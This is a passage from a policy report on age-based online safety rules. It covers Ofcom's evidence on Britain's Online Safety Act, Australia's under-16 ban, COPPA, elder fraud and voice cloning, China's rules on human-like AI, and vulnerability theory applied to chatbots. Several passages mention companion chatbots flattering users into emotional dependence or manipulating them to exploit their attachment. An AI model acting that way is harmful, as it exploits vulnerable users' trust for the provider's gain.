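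Ofcom also surveyed children about age checks. Among 8- to 17-year-olds in Great Britain with their own profile on a social media service in the survey, the share who remembered being asked to prove their age rose from 41 per cent in July 2025 to 51 per cent in January 2026. Of those who remembered being asked, the share who had met a check stronger than stating their own age rose from 25 to 43 per cent. Multiplying the figures suggests that the share of all children with profiles who had met a strong check rose from about 10 to about 22 per cent. Nearly four in five had not met one, or had not noticed it, in January 2026.

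Pornography sites changed the most. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular in Britain had age checks, up from 41 in August 2025, and another ten blocked British users. At most a quarter of the sites with the least traffic had checks, compared with about 90 per cent of the busiest.

Ofcom's enforcement had some effect. By July 2026 it had investigated the providers of 88 adult services, and 73 per cent of those services had added checks or blocked British users. Across the whole Act, Ofcom reported investigating more than 100 platforms and imposing over £6 million in fines in the first 18 months. In September 2026 it opened an investigation into whether Aylo, which runs Pornhub, was keeping children away from pornography (Ofcom, 2026).

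Social media companies did less. Five of the nine services in Ofcom's sample asked for an age check only when a user tried to open adult material, and between 2 and 5 per cent of their British users completed one each month. Four of those five accepted face estimates with no safety margin above 18, although such estimates let many 17-year-olds through. The other four services took the user's stated birth date and then used software to infer age from behaviour. Ofcom suspects some of these systems missed large numbers of children.

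Some changes were unrelated to age checks. In May 2026, the British radio station LBC reported that the gaming platform Roblox had promised to let parents switch off direct chat for under-16s. Ofcom's chief executive said that pressure on companies had brought significant improvements, particularly against grooming.

### What British children saw before and after July 2025

Most of the evidence on children themselves comes from Ofcom, whose studies differ in what they can measure.

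| Ofcom study | Sample | Dates | Design | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company data on age checks | 32 services, not representative | January to December 2025 | Compulsory requests for information | What companies changed |
| Survey on age checks | 414 children aged 8 to 17 at first, 554 at the end, all with a profile and asked their age | July 2025 to January 2026 | Four rounds of a survey | What companies changed, as far as children noticed |
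| Survey on harmful content | 1,396 children aged 11 to 17, then 1,625 | March to April 2025, then November to December 2025 | Online survey before and after the duties began | What children met |
| Device tracking | 701 children aged 8 to 14 | October 2025 to March 2026 | Software recorded visits to sites and apps over 28 days | What children met |
| Insights panel | 18 children aged 8 to 17, all keen internet users | March 2025 to February 2026 | Diaries and interviews | What children met, and partly how they felt |

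The survey on harmful content in Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) is the most direct test of the Act. Its results cover the four weeks before each child answered.

| Children aged 11 to 17 who | Before the duties | After |
|---|---|---|
| Saw any listed kind of harmful content | 70% | 73% |
| Saw pornography or content on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | 30% | 31% |
| Saw bullying content | 58% | 62% |
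| Saw something inappropriate that upset, scared or discomforted them | 29% | 24% |
| Were always or mostly happy that what they saw suited their age | 81% | 74% |

The rise from 70 to 73 per cent could easily be chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 3.2 points either way for simple random samples of this size. A large improvement is still unlikely. Even if the margin is doubled to allow for how the panel recruits children, the true change would lie between a fall of about 3 points and a rise of about 9.

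The measure is crude because it counts a child who saw one bullying post the same as a child who saw fifty. The average number of kinds of harmful content that children reported did not change much either, at nearly five in both rounds. Fewer children in the second round remembered something upsetting, but fewer were also happy that what they saw suited their age.

There is also no comparison group, because the duties began for all British children at once. If harmful content was growing for other reasons, the Act could have limited that growth without causing a fall.

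### Visits to pornography sites

Age checks should have the clearest effect on pornography sites, where the aim is simply to keep children out. Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement* (2026) used tracking software and found that 54 of 701 children, or 8 per cent, visited at least one such site in a month. About half of the 54 visited only sites with age checks. The other 26 visited at least one site without checks, where they spent about 14 minutes each over the month and most likely saw pornography.

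About 65 per cent of visits lasted under 10 seconds and another 22 per cent lasted under 30. Ofcom reads this as children moving quickly from site to site in search of one that would let them in. Of the 257 sites the children visited, 118 had age checks, 18 blocked British users and 121 were open to anyone. Of the children who visited these sites, 62 per cent had come directly from a search engine at least once. In May 2026, a third of first-page Google results for general pornography searches led to unprotected sites.

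The study can't show whether visits fell after the Act, because Ofcom changed its method after an earlier round and doesn't compare the two rounds. Five children visited pornography sites in both. Their combined visits to Pornhub, which added age checks in July 2025, dropped from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One boy spent 26 minutes on Pornhub in the first round. In the second, when he was 14, he spent an hour across 25 sites, including 25 minutes on one with no age check. Being older might explain some of the increase.

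The tracking probably misses some use. On an iPhone, turning on a personal virtual private network (VPN), which hides a device's location, switches off the study's software. Children who know they are being watched may also behave differently. Ofcom left one child out of the averages because that child accounted for more than half of all the time the panel spent on these sites. The checks seem to work on the sites that have them, but much of the benefit is lost while children can easily find sites without them.

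Traffic from all users, including adults, followed a similar pattern. Among 58 sites that Ofcom followed, estimated visitor numbers fell sharply at those with checks. Traffic to the 17 sites without checks was broadly stable overall, but rose at 10 of them.

### Are children better off?

Ofcom published its first statutory review of harmful content, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026), the share of children encountering harmful content had not changed significantly in the first nine months of the duties. Ofcom found no new evidence that the effects on children had become more or less severe, and children still reported that such content harmed their well-being. Ofcom recommended giving content about depression and body stigma a higher priority under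 the Act.

These findings are mostly about exposure, but they are easily mistaken for findings about harm. William (2026), in *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*, reported for the Press Association that the measures had not "significantly" changed how many children suffer harm. That is probably true, but the research mainly tracked how many children encountered the material.

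Children's accounts suggest modest gains at best. In Ofcom's survey on age checks, 56 per cent of children with social media profiles noticed a change after July 2025, but only 16 per cent said they saw less upsetting or inappropriate material. In October 2025, 9 per cent of parents said their children saw less of it. Ofcom's *Children's Online Insights Panel* (2026) includes two 12-year-olds who said that TikTok's "not interested" button had improved their feeds, and others who had got around screen-time limits. Internet Matters, an online safety charity, also found some positive change since July 2025, but said that harm continued.

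None of these studies tracks children's rates of depression, self-harm or lost sleep. These outcomes have many causes, so an effect of the Act might be hard to detect even with good data.

### Australia's minimum age of 16

Under Australia's simpler rule, in force since 10 December 2025, the largest social media platforms must take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Companies can face fines of up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty. Within about five weeks, the platforms had removed or restricted some 4.7 million accounts. Australia has fewer than three million children aged 8 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or out of use.

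The panel run by eSafety, the regulator, shows a smaller effect. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the share of children with accounts fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, and the share using the platforms from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. The ban removed about one account holder in five but only about one user in twenty.

Children who use platforms without their own account probably explain the difference. If every account holder was also a user, the share of children using a platform this way rose from 33.5 to 39.4 per cent, which offsets more than half of the fall in accounts. A child who watches YouTube without signing in, or on a parent's account, may also lose the protections of a teenager's account.

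Some children lost their accounts in the first days of December, so a baseline taken that month may miss part of the fall in use. Four months is also too short to judge a rule that may work best on children who have not yet opened accounts. The panel's two figures measure use, and a fall in use benefits children only if the use was harmful or they replaced it with something better.

Children who lose access to social media may turn to chatbots instead. The Australian age limit doesn't cover standalone chatbots, because it applies to services that let users interact with each other. Neither of the panel's figures would show a shift from social media to chatbots. A rise in chatbot use in Australia would not prove one either, because use is rising in Britain, where no ban is in force yet. A survey conducted between late 2025 and early 2026 found that 56 per cent of British children aged 8 to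 17 had used AI tools. By November 2026, Ofcom put the share of children using chatbots at eight in ten, though the two surveys may have asked different questions.

### The older American record

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires a parent's consent before a website collects personal information from a child under 13. It covers sites aimed at children and sites whose operators actually know a user is under 13. Many general-audience platforms responded by banning children under 13, which was cheaper than seeking parental consent.

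In July 2011 danah boyd and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14 for *Why parents help their children lie to Facebook about age*. Among parents of 12-year-olds, 55 per cent said the child had a Facebook account, although Facebook's minimum age was 13. Of those parents, 82 per cent knew about the account when the child signed up, and 76 per cent helped create it. The survey is old, covers one platform and measures evasion rather than harm. It still suggests that any rule that depends on parents entering a child's true age may be evaded, because many parents thought the age limit was wrong for their own child.

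In 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle regulators' claims that YouTube had illegally collected children's data without consent. From January 2020 YouTube stopped showing personalised advertising on videos made for children and disabled comments on them. *COPPAcalypse?*, by Johnson, Lin, Cooper and Zhong, compared children's channels with other channels in a sample of 5,066 top American channels. The children's channels produced about 13 per cent less content than they otherwise would have, and their views fell by about 22 per cent.

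This is evidence of how companies and creators changed their behavior. Children gained privacy, but advertising to them became less profitable and creators made fewer videos for them. The study doesn't show whether the videos that went unmade would have been good.

### Why are the results weak?

Evasion of age checks accounts for little of the harmful content British children see on social media. In Ofcom's research, 16 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get around age checks, and 5 per cent said they had done so in the past year. A quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN in the six months before March 2026, but only 5 per cent said they had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. Another 11 per cent gave no reason. Even if that 11 per cent were all evading age checks, the total would be 16 per cent, far below the 73 per cent who saw harmful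 content.

Children usually come across this content without looking for it. Of those who had seen some, 35 per cent came across it while scrolling a personal feed, 21 per cent in comments and 1 per cent by searching for it. Giving a false birth date is the more important form of evasion. About 90 per cent of 8- to 12-year-olds used at least one service with a minimum age of 13 or more, though some may have had supervised YouTube accounts.

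**Poor enforcement** better explains the results for pornography. Most of the services Ofcom investigated either added age checks or withdrew from Britain, so enforcement works where it happens. But around 20,000 pornography sites have British visitors, and Ofcom had opened cases covering 88. Since January 2026 the number of top-100 sites with checks has been falling, as sites without them become more popular. A regulator can't investigate thousands of small foreign sites one by one, which is why Ofcom is now talking to Google and Bing about their search results.

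Enforcement also came up at a House of Lords hearing on 3 November, recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a transcript the witnesses had not yet had a chance to correct. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former minister responsible for the policy, said the Act allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take. Lorna Woods, an internet law professor whose work shaped the Act, said Ofcom had concentrated on the few measures the Act specifically mentioned, such as age checks and removing illegal content. All the witnesses had helped create the Act, so it is natural for them to blame how Ofcom has applied it. Woods's point is still convincing because it fits Ofcom's own figures, which show a great many age checks and little change in what children see.

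Wright also suggested that harms are multiplying, so a lack of progress might not be failure. The survey gives this limited support because it compared the same categories of content in both rounds. A new kind of harm would not have raised the total, although more bullying would have.

The short follow-up is a reasonable explanation for the survey's results, since its second round came only four months after the duties began. Woods told the committee that enforcement had barely started. That explanation was weaker by October, when Ofcom still found no significant change after nine months. But changes to feeds may take longer than changes to sign-up pages, and another year or two of data could show a different result.

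The weak results on social media are most likely due to a mistaken approach, at least where that approach relies on age checks. Age checks help when a whole site is unsuitable for children. They do much less on a platform that welcomes teenagers and officially bans the worst material, because the harm there comes from posts that the company fails to remove and its feed then recommends. Ofcom similarly says that age checks, content moderation and recommendation systems have to work together. The Act already imposes duties on moderation and recommendation systems, so the remedy may be stricter enforcement rather than a new law.

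### Which lessons apply to chatbots?

A chatbot has no feed and no other users who could bully a child or post material that needs moderating. The company's own model produces every reply, so the company can test how often the model encourages self-harm before releasing it, and has a weaker excuse when things go wrong. The moderation failures in the British evidence are therefore a poor guide to how well chatbot laws will work. If anything, rules on what a chatbot may say to a child should be easier to follow than rules on what millions of users may post.

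Harm to children from chatbots is harder for outsiders to see than harm from social media. Researchers can search public posts or check what a feed recommends to a test account, but a chatbot's conversations with a particular child are private and may go on for months. Companies hold the records, so California's independent audits may matter more than its age checks.

The evidence on pornography sites carries over better to chatbots. A teenager turned away by a large chatbot company can look for a smaller one, just as the 14-year-old in Ofcom's study found a site without an age check. A companion app is cheap to build on an openly available model, and its maker may be in another country. SB 1119 lets companies avoid most duties by excluding children, which could send a 14-year-old in California to an app with no suicide protocol. The YouTube study similarly suggests that companies tend to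 offer children less when they earn less from them.

Parents could weaken the rules too. California's phone-based age signal will often rely on an age that a parent typed in. The Facebook survey suggests that many parents would enter a false age if the true one blocked something they thought harmless. They might be more careful with a chatbot that simulates romance than they were with a social network in 2011, but a two-hour limit on a chatbot that also helps with homework is the sort of rule they would get around.

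Australia's experience is a reason to regulate use and not just accounts. Some chatbots work without signing in, so a rule covering only account holders would miss children who never register. New York avoids this problem by treating users as minors if the company has not checked their age.

Legislators will also need measurements taken before the rules begin. Ofcom could compare exposure before and after July 2025 only because it had surveyed children that spring. It had no usable baseline for visits to pornography sites. A survey of teenagers in New York and California before those states' new duties begin in 2027 could ask how long they talk to chatbots, what they discuss and whether they see less of their friends. In Britain, Ofcom found that 11 per cent of children who use AI had used it for conversation or friendship. That is about 6 per cent of all children aged 8 to 17, so a survey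 would need several thousand respondents to detect a change among them.

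## Can rules built around age protect older people?

Legislators who write extra protections for children often turn to older people next. Most of the tools in SB 1119 would not suit older people, because a child's protections rely on an adult who can overrule the child. An adult keeps full legal capacity for life unless someone shows, usually to a court, that they have lost it. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody may treat a person as incapable "merely because he makes an unwise decision". A law that let a daughter control her 78-year-old mother's chatbot settings, or limited the mother to two hours a day, would take away a right the mother has had for sixty years.

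Older people also differ widely from one another. By a 2022 national estimate, about 3 per cent of Americans aged 65 to 69 have dementia, compared with about 35 per cent of those aged 90 or over. Unlike childhood, which ends on a fixed birthday, old age has no agreed starting point in American law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses 60, a Texas banking law uses 65 and a federal sentencing law on telemarketing fraud uses 55. Age checks designed for children don't help either. California's device signal, for example, would be the same for a 25-year-old as for a 78-year-old.

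### Do older people fall for fraud more often?

Fraud is the main harm to older people that official figures measure. But most victims never report it, and a 2025 federal audit found that the government had no common estimate of its size. The FTC counts consumer scams of every kind, while the FBI counts crimes committed over the internet. AARP, an American association for people over 50, notes that the two datasets overlap, so adding them would count some victims twice. The FTC figures below are from *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) and *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (Inland News Today, 2026). The FBI figures are from HousingWire and PPC Land.

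| People aged 60 and over, 2025 | FTC | FBI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 469,597, of which about 123,000 involved a loss | 201,266 |
| Total reported losses | About $3 billion | $7.75 billion |
| Change in losses since 2024 | Up 25% | Up 59% |
| Average loss | About $24,000 per report with a loss | $38,500 |
| Reported losing about $100,000 or more | 6,769 people | 12,444 people |

Older people do not seem to fall for fraud more often than younger adults, but they lose more each time. In the FTC's 2023 data, people aged 60 and over were less likely than those aged 18 to 59 to report losing money. Among people in their twenties who reported a fraud, 44 per cent had lost money, compared with about 25 per cent of people in their seventies. The median loss was about $480 for people in their twenties, $804 for people in their seventies and $1,450 for those aged 80 and over. The FTC put the median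 for the oldest group above $1,600 in 2024.

These figures give the share of reports that involve a loss, not the share of people who lose money. Retired people who recognise a scam and report it without losing money make their age group look more careful. Wealth probably explains part of the difference in losses. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*, points out that baby boomers hold about 51 per cent of American wealth, so a criminal who succeeds with one of them has more to take.

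A few thousand people account for most of the money older Americans report losing to scams. About 6 per cent of the older victims in the FTC's 2025 data lost $100,000 or more, roughly $310,000 each, and together they accounted for 70 per cent of the losses. Most reported losses were under $1,000, according to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026). Any protection for older people's savings therefore has to stop a small number of very large payments. Investment fraud caused the largest losses, at $1.06 billion, and victims often said that the criminals first reached them on social media. The FTC estimates the true cost at between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion, a wide range because nobody knows how many large losses go unreported.

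### Voice cloning

In a voice-cloning scam, a criminal copies someone's voice from a recording and uses it on the phone, perhaps to play a grandson who is in jail and needs bail money. Academic researchers were among the first to warn of this kind of fraud, well before the tools became cheap:

- In 2015, researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham showed that a converted voice could fool speaker-recognition software and often human listeners.
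- In 2017, Lyrebird, a Canadian start-up with a voice-copying product, warned on its own website that people could use the technology for fraud.
- In 2019, news reports described one of the first known thefts. The head of a British energy company sent about €220,000 after a call that seemed to come from his boss at the German parent company.
- In January 2020, the FTC held a workshop on voice cloning.
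- In March 2023, the FTC warned families about cloned voices in fake emergencies.

The rules that followed apply whatever the victim's age. In February 2024 the US communications regulator, the FCC, ruled that existing limits on artificial voices in phone calls cover AI-generated voices, so callers generally need consent to use them. The ruling came weeks after a robocall imitated President Biden before the New Hampshire primary, which suggests that it was prompted more by election interference than by fraud against grandparents. An FTC rule in force since April 2024 bans impersonating businesses and government agencies. The FTC also proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, which would cover a scammer posing as a grandson. In China, draft rules would restrict the use of other people's personal information to create "digital humans", according to Reuters' *China proposes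 labelling digital humans and banning virtual intimacy for minors* (2026).

AI is still a small part of recorded fraud. The FBI began tracking complaints that mention AI in 2025. That year, people aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of them and reported losses of $352 million, about 1.6 per cent of all complaints from that age group and 4.5 per cent of its losses. The category includes more than cloned voices, but it leaves out victims who never realised the voice was fake, so the true figure is probably higher.

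### American laws on elder fraud

Many American states let a bank or broker hold a suspicious payment from an older customer's account. Under a Texas law from 2017, a bank that suspects exploitation can hold a payment for ten business days if the customer is 65 or over or has a disability, and the authorities can ask for up to 30 more. Washington's law is narrower, because being 60 or over qualifies a customer only if they are also unable to look after themselves. Since 2018, a rule from FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, has given brokers nationwide a similar power for clients aged 65 and over.

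These laws seem to help a little. In a 2020 working paper, the economists Carlin, Umar and Yi compared states that adopted them at different times and found that they reduced suspected cases of elder financial abuse by about 4 to 6 per cent. Financial firms report those cases, so some of the drop could reflect what firms chose to report.

Other laws increase the penalties for harming older people. In California, the maximum prison term for a large theft rises from three years to four if the victim is 65 or over, and a court can triple some civil awards to older people. Longer sentences probably do little to deter a criminal in another country who does not expect to be arrested. Payment holds are more useful because the bank can act before the money is gone, and it does not need to know whether the voice on the phone was real.

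### China's measures on human-like AI

China names older people in an AI-specific rule, its Interim Measures on human-like AI services. The measures cover products that simulate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. They exclude customer service, study tools and other services without such a relationship. The government published a draft in December 2025 and the final text on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July.

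China's draft rules on human-like AI treated older people rather like children. Companies would have had to guide older users to name an emergency contact, according to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. The draft would also have banned chatbots from imitating an older user's relatives, according to Singer and Sheehan (2026), *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*.

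The final text dropped that ban. According to a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), it prohibits virtual relatives and partners only for minors. The emergency contact rule now applies to everyone, so a company must ask each user for their age and for a guardian or emergency contact. It must intervene and promptly reach that person if it finds that the user is suffering a major financial loss or shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm. If a widow told her chatbot that she was sending her savings to an investment adviser she had met online, the company might have to contact the son she had named as her emergency contact.

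The one article specifically about older users requires companies to:

- give them guidance on healthy use;
- display risk warnings prominently;
- answer their questions and requests for help promptly.

The measures do not say at what age these duties begin. Chen (2026) reports in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* that the measures also encourage companies to offer older people more companionship.

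The strongest protections apply to all users. Companies may not flatter users into emotional dependence or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and must stop when a user asks to leave. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, which Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) converts to about $30,000. That is trivial for a large company, but officials can also order it to stop the service. The measures have applied for less than five months, which is too short to judge their effect on fraud or dependence.

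### Do universal protections work better?

American phone companies must verify that a caller has the right to use the number shown on the screen, and the largest companies had to start doing so in 2021. By 2024, complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls had fallen by more than half. Over the same period, older people's reported fraud losses rose from $1.0 billion to $2.4 billion. Verifying numbers may well have reduced nuisance calls, but it can't stop a criminal who uses a valid number or who finds victims on social media.

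Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to repay customers whom a criminal tricks into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the bank that holds the criminal's account also has a reason to close it. In the first nine months, banks returned about 88 per cent of the money lost in cases the rule covers, according to the payments regulator. In 2023, victims recovered about 62 per cent of their losses to this type of fraud, though the two figures do not cover exactly the same cases. American law generally requires a refund only when a thief makes the payment, not when the customer does.

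Refunds compensate victims more reliably than they prevent fraud. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade body, the number of such frauds in Britain fell by 20 per cent in 2024, but losses fell by only 2 per cent, to £451 million. Most of that year came before the refund rule took effect. In the first half of 2025 the number of cases fell again, while losses rose by 12 per cent. British banks can also hold a suspicious payment by a customer of any age for up to 72 hours longer than usual. That power began in the same month as the refund rule, so their effects are hard to separate.

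Australia reduced scam losses without compulsory refunds. In 2023 its government opened a National Anti-Scam Centre to share information among banks, phone companies, online platforms and the police. Reported losses fell by about 26 per cent in 2024, while older Americans' losses rose by about as much. The centre may not explain the whole fall, because banks and phone companies were also tightening their own controls.

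The British cap on reimbursement seriously limits what the older people who lose most can recover. An American who lost $310,000 would get back little more than a third of it under the British rule. If she had first moved the money to her own account on a cryptocurrency exchange and sent it to the criminal from there, she might recover nothing, because the rule does not cover that route. Payment holds protect better against very large losses, and a bank can apply them to unusual payments by customers of any age.

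The British rule also gives extra help to vulnerable customers of any age, meaning those whose circumstances made them especially susceptible to harm. A bank can normally refuse to refund someone who was grossly careless, and can deduct up to £100 from each claim, but it can do neither if the customer was vulnerable. A newly bereaved man of 45 could qualify while a sharp investor of 80 might not. The bank judges whether a customer was vulnerable after the fraud, so the exception affects who gets their money back but doesn't prevent the loss.

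### An 80-year-old who wants a companion

China's draft would have prohibited an 80-year-old woman from using a companion chatbot that talks like her late husband, even if she was not confused and knew it was a machine. A 40-year-old man could have had the same service. The final text allows her to use it. The draft was paternalistic in this case because it would have overridden her choice for her own good.

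The best defence of the draft is that understanding a product does not protect people from its effects. Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Machines*, warn that even fully aware users can form deep attachments to AI systems. A company could use an older user's attachment to sell her a more expensive subscription, or to keep her talking when she would rather go to bed. That is a reason to restrict what the company does with the attachment, as China's ban on manipulation does for users of every age, but not to forbid a conversation that may be the best part of her day. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, contrasts the American preference for leaving such relationships to the user's choice with China's more protective approach, but a ban on manipulation is compatible with both.

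A short hold on a large payment is easier to justify. John Stuart Mill thought it acceptable to stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Similarly, the woman does not want to send $40,000 to a stranger who sounds like her grandson. If she still wants to pay after the bank explains its suspicion, the bank has much less reason to hold the money. The hold should also be brief because delaying the payment does harm if the emergency is real.

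The compulsory emergency contact is harder to defend. She may have nobody to name, or only a son who is taking her money, as relatives are often the people who exploit older adults. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that a contact should receive warnings and help with decisions, but should not control access to the service. They also criticise the Chinese measures for sorting users by age alone, when China's Civil Code also considers mental condition. Yet the clause they propose would require the contact's consent before a company offered companionship to users with mental health problems. If the woman became depressed after her husband's death, she could lose a choice that the age-based rules had left to her.

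The rules for American brokers are a better model. Brokers must ask customers of every age for a trusted contact, and customers can refuse. A chatbot company could do the same and let users decide which events would justify a call to that contact, such as talk of suicide or a plan to send a large sum to someone they have never met.

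## Does membership of a group identify the people most at risk?

British banks decide whether a fraud victim was vulnerable by considering what was happening in the customer's life, while SB 1119 uses the user's age. Age is much easier to check, but it works well as a trigger only if the people it covers are the ones most likely to be harmed.

### Why use groups at all?

A company can apply a group rule, such as one for minors, before the first conversation. A user's age doesn't depend on what she types, and a regulator can ask the company to show how it checked. Age assurance makes mistakes, especially near 18, but the user's actual age settles whether a result was right. People could disagree indefinitely about whether someone was lonely enough to need protection.

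Some protections, such as SB 1119's limit of two hours a day, are acceptable only when they apply to a particular group. A law that had to treat everybody alike would probably leave them out.

Group membership matters most when no single conversation reveals the danger. Xu and colleagues criticise group rules but accept this argument for minors. They worry that thousands of ordinary conversations could teach a child what to expect from a relationship before the child can question it. A chatbot that is always available and never takes offence is an odd model of friendship for a 14-year-old. Each conversation might look harmless, so the child's age would be the only sign of risk. This is still a hypothesis, since nobody has yet grown up with these chatbots.

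### What research ethics learned from its lists

Medical research has used lists of vulnerable groups for decades. Under US federal rules, review boards, the committees that approve studies on people, must require extra safeguards when participants are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. Iltis (2024), in *Vulnerability in Biomedical Research*, quotes the rules' older list, which named children, prisoners, pregnant women, mentally disabled people, and economically or educationally disadvantaged people. A revision that took effect in 2018 removed pregnant women, although separate rules on research during pregnancy remain.

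In 2004 the bioethicist Carol Levine and her colleagues argued that lists of protected groups restrict people who don't need protection and miss people who need it but fit no category.

Treating psychiatric patients as a vulnerable group can restrict people who don't need protection. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* examines their exclusion from genetic research in low- and middle-income countries. Many people with a mental illness can decide for themselves whether to join a study, and *Shared decision making in mental health* points out that excluding them also leaves doctors knowing less about their illnesses. The label therefore harms the group it was meant to protect. Something similar could happen with chatbots, because a company that bars teenagers has little reason to study how its chatbot affects them, although some will use it anyway.

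The old list is an example of the second error because it did not mention terminal illness. It missed the patient with terminal cancer who joins an early drug trial out of desperation, just as an age rule misses the 40-year-old man.

Levine's group proposed "special scrutiny", which would protect everyone taking part in a study, including people not on any list of vulnerable groups. In *Group questions value of vulnerability designation*, Levine denied that this meant abandoning the idea of vulnerability, as some readers had thought. Levine said that children still need their own protections and that review boards should also ask what in each study might make particular people vulnerable. Applied to chatbots, this approach would mean examining products with risky features, such as simulated romance, more closely, whoever uses them.

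### Layers of vulnerability

The Argentine philosopher Florencia Luna proposes treating vulnerability as layers instead of a label. In her view, a person is vulnerable to a particular harm in particular circumstances, and can gain or lose layers as life changes. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* retells her example, in which being a woman does not by itself make someone vulnerable. A woman becomes vulnerable if her country restricts reproductive rights, and more so if she is also poor and cannot read.

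*Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* explains two ideas that later versions of the theory add. A trigger, in Luna's sense, is the condition that turns a layer of vulnerability into harm. A cascading layer is one that leads to others. The 40-year-old man's lost job might be a cascading layer if it left him in debt and without the colleagues he used to talk to, and an eviction letter might be the trigger.

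Luna would deal first with the layers that threaten the most serious and probable harm, and treat cascading ones as especially urgent. *Layered vulnerability and researchers’ responsibilities* applied her steps to research with Kenyan adolescents who had lived with HIV since birth. It found that some sources of vulnerability, and of resilience, may become clear only once a study is under way, and a check at sign-up would miss those too.

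Layers of vulnerability describe people better than group labels do, but they are harder to write into law. A review board can spend an afternoon on a study of 200 people, but a chatbot company may have hundreds of millions of users and can't consider each one individually.

The American legal theorist Martha Fineman questions the division between vulnerable and ordinary people, arguing that law should start from the vulnerability everyone shares. Her theory is a good argument for universal safeguards, but a regulator with a small budget can't use it to decide whom to help first. In *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices*, Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues (2026) accept that everyone is vulnerable but add that pressures such as discrimination and surveillance put some people in much greater danger. They also point out that this danger varies among children.

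### Governing situations instead of groups

Xu and colleagues draw on Levine, Luna and Fineman in their 2026 proposal for chatbots. They make three objections to lists of vulnerable groups:

- **A list is never complete.** Bereaved people, carers and refugees all have a claim to be on it, and one person may belong to several groups with conflicting rules. If a company applies the strictest rule, people with several problems face the most restrictions. If it applies whichever rule matches first, protection becomes arbitrary.
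- **A list treats vulnerability as fixed.** Someone who is secure in January may not be in March, after a divorce or a diagnosis. The same person may also be hard to mislead about facts but quick to become attached.
- **A list turns into a label.** Labels can stigmatise people and give others an excuse to overrule them, while people on no list go unprotected.

They propose that rules should respond to "vulnerability situations", which combine the user's condition, the topic of the conversation, how the relationship with the chatbot is developing, and the product's design. They describe five types, which often overlap.

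| Situation | How a caring reply can do harm | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | It soothes the user when they need urgent help | Interrupt, say plainly that the matter is urgent and give emergency contacts |
| Emotional | Constant reassurance makes the user need more of it | Acknowledge the distress without amplifying it, and limit long exchanges |
| Cognitive | Agreement makes a false belief seem confirmed | Put accuracy before agreement, and separate feelings from facts |
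| Autonomy | The user gradually hands decisions to the chatbot | Show the alternatives and support the user's own reasoning |
| Relational | The chatbot takes the place of other people | Claim no special bond, and encourage contact with others |

The widow could be in an emotional situation on the anniversary of her husband's death but not the following week. The physical category also covers long-term illness, where Xu and colleagues want practical help and warn against treating every conversation as an emergency.

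In this scheme, group membership still raises the level of protection before anything has happened, and it can make a requirement stricter once a problem appears. For example, a reply that is acceptable for an adult if it carries a warning might be unacceptable for a child. Xu and colleagues reject membership as the only trigger. They use it to decide where to look, then choose what to do based on the situation.

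If a child's age is the only sign of some dangers, a company has to know the child's age, so the proposal doesn't remove the need for age assurance. The proposal mainly improves protection for adults, whom most group rules ignore.

### Can a chatbot recognise distress reliably?

A system that responds to distress has to look for it in private conversations. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues call this kind of problem a "protection paradox". A journalist had asked one of them to use facial recognition and emotion detection to count the children in profitable YouTube family videos, as evidence for stricter rules. Helping would have subjected the children to the kind of surveillance that made them need protection.

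A chatbot already has to process what a user writes in order to answer, and California already requires a suicide protocol, so the worry should be about how much more the company infers and how long it keeps the result. Xu and colleagues would allow only the inferences a reply needs. A chatbot can avoid confirming a user's belief that his neighbours are spying on him without deciding that he has psychosis. Its assessments should expire, users should be able to dispute them, and any intervention should be proportionate and easy to reverse.

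This works for an emergency but less well for dependence that develops slowly. Xu and colleagues say that growing attachment shows only across many conversations, yet they also want assessments to expire. A company needs to keep past assessments to see a trend, but keeping them builds the sort of profile Xu and colleagues oppose. New York's limit on using old personal information could make the trend harder to see for minors, for whom slow harm matters most. A company could instead record how long someone talks each night without recording what they talk about. That would show heavy use, which is not always dependence.

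The other problem is that, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, current systems cannot reliably recognise situations. Their paper gives no accuracy figures, and there is little other public evidence. Even experts disagree about how to handle these conversations. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI in 2025 agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

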